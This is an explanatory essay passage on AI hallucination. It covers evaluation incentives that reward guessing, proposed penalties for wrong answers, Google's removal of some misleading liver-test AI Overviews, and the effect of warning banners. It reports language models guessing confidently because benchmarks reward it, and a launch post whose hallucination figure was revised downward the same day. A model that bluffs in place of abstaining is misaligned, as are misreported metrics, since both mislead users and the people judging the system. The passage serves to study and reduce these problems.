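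OpenAI's published rates are much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. The gap between 2% and 50% is too large for the two companies to have been measuring the same thing. A company that publishes a hallucination rate should state which questions it used and what it divided by.

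Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers score models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses will never score lower than one that answers "I don't know", and will usually score higher. They argue that adding a few separate hallucination tests won't help much while the tests that dominate the rankings still reward guessing. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

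They propose stating a confidence level t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is one point at 50% and nine at 90%. This is the same abstention condition as before, with b equal to 1 and s equal to the penalty, so a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. For a void query on which a correct answer gains 10 and a failure loses 100, the confidence level would be about 91%.

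Artificial Analysis already counts not guessing for 5% of its headline ranking, alongside 10% for accuracy on the same test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Those weights are enough to discourage blind guessing. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest, with one guess in ten correct, would gain 0.4 points for accuracy and lose 5 for guessing. Developers can build the same incentive into training. For example, *TruthRL*, by Wei and colleagues, gives a model different rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

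Guessing has also become less common in some models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate on an older version of the test fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But it rose again with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures are only indirect evidence about data voids, because the models had no access to the web during the test. They show whether a model can detect the limits of its memory. In a void that contains a false page, the model has a source to rely on and may detect no uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues describe asking a chatbot for one researcher's birthday three times and getting three different wrong dates. A system could withhold its answer when repeated attempts disagree like this. But if the chatbot had used the same false page each time, its answers would probably have agreed.

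### Liver tests

Google's response to a newspaper investigation shows how hard it is to withhold answers one phrase at a time. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving people misleading health information. In one case, which experts called "dangerous" and "alarming", false information about liver function tests could have led people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). The Overviews gave ranges of numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality (Storyboard18, *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*).

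Google then removed the Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither search still produced one. But The Guardian found that slightly reworded versions could still produce one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. A spokesperson said Google doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when Overviews lack context or fall short of its policies.

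In 2024 Google wrote that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one and prefers changes that cover broad sets of queries, including new ones. The liver removals look much narrower. Suppose people ask about liver test results in a thousand wordings, and the two best-known wordings make up 40% of the searches. Removing the Overviews for those two leaves the other 60% unprotected, and a journalist who checks the original wording will find nothing wrong.

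The system gave one answer to people who needed different ones. There was no data void, since hospitals and charities publish plenty of material about liver tests. A ceiling on failures for the whole subject might have missed the problem, because the same range could be right for many of the people who asked and wrong for others. A company would need to test the answer separately for, say, older women and young men, or have the system ask for the missing details before giving any numbers.

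### Answering with a warning

A company can also show the answer with a warning. Robertson and colleagues note that warning banners in web search generally seem to help people judge poor or biased results, but they cite one worrying exception. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results, but warning banners may backfire* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports online experiments with searches about COVID-19, in which a warning about unreliable sources made people trust accurate results less. Misinformation placed above the accurate results had no such effect.

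Robertson and colleagues describe this effect as small, and it concerned lists of results, so it may not carry over to AI answers. But it means a warning reduces the value of every correct answer it accompanies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning leads half of the people who get a wrong answer to disregard it, and 20% of those who get a right one. For the void query that fails 30% of the time, the answer is worth 0.56 × b − 15 with the warning and 0.7 × b − 30 without it. Withholding is best if b is below about 27, a warning is best between 27 and 107, and a plain answer is best above that.

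The middle range shrinks if the warning is badly targeted or too familiar. If the warning deterred 40% of the people with right answers and only 20% of those with wrong ones, it would never be the best choice. A specific warning, such as "only the manufacturer's website makes this claim," might work better than a general one because it gives people a reason to doubt that particular answer.
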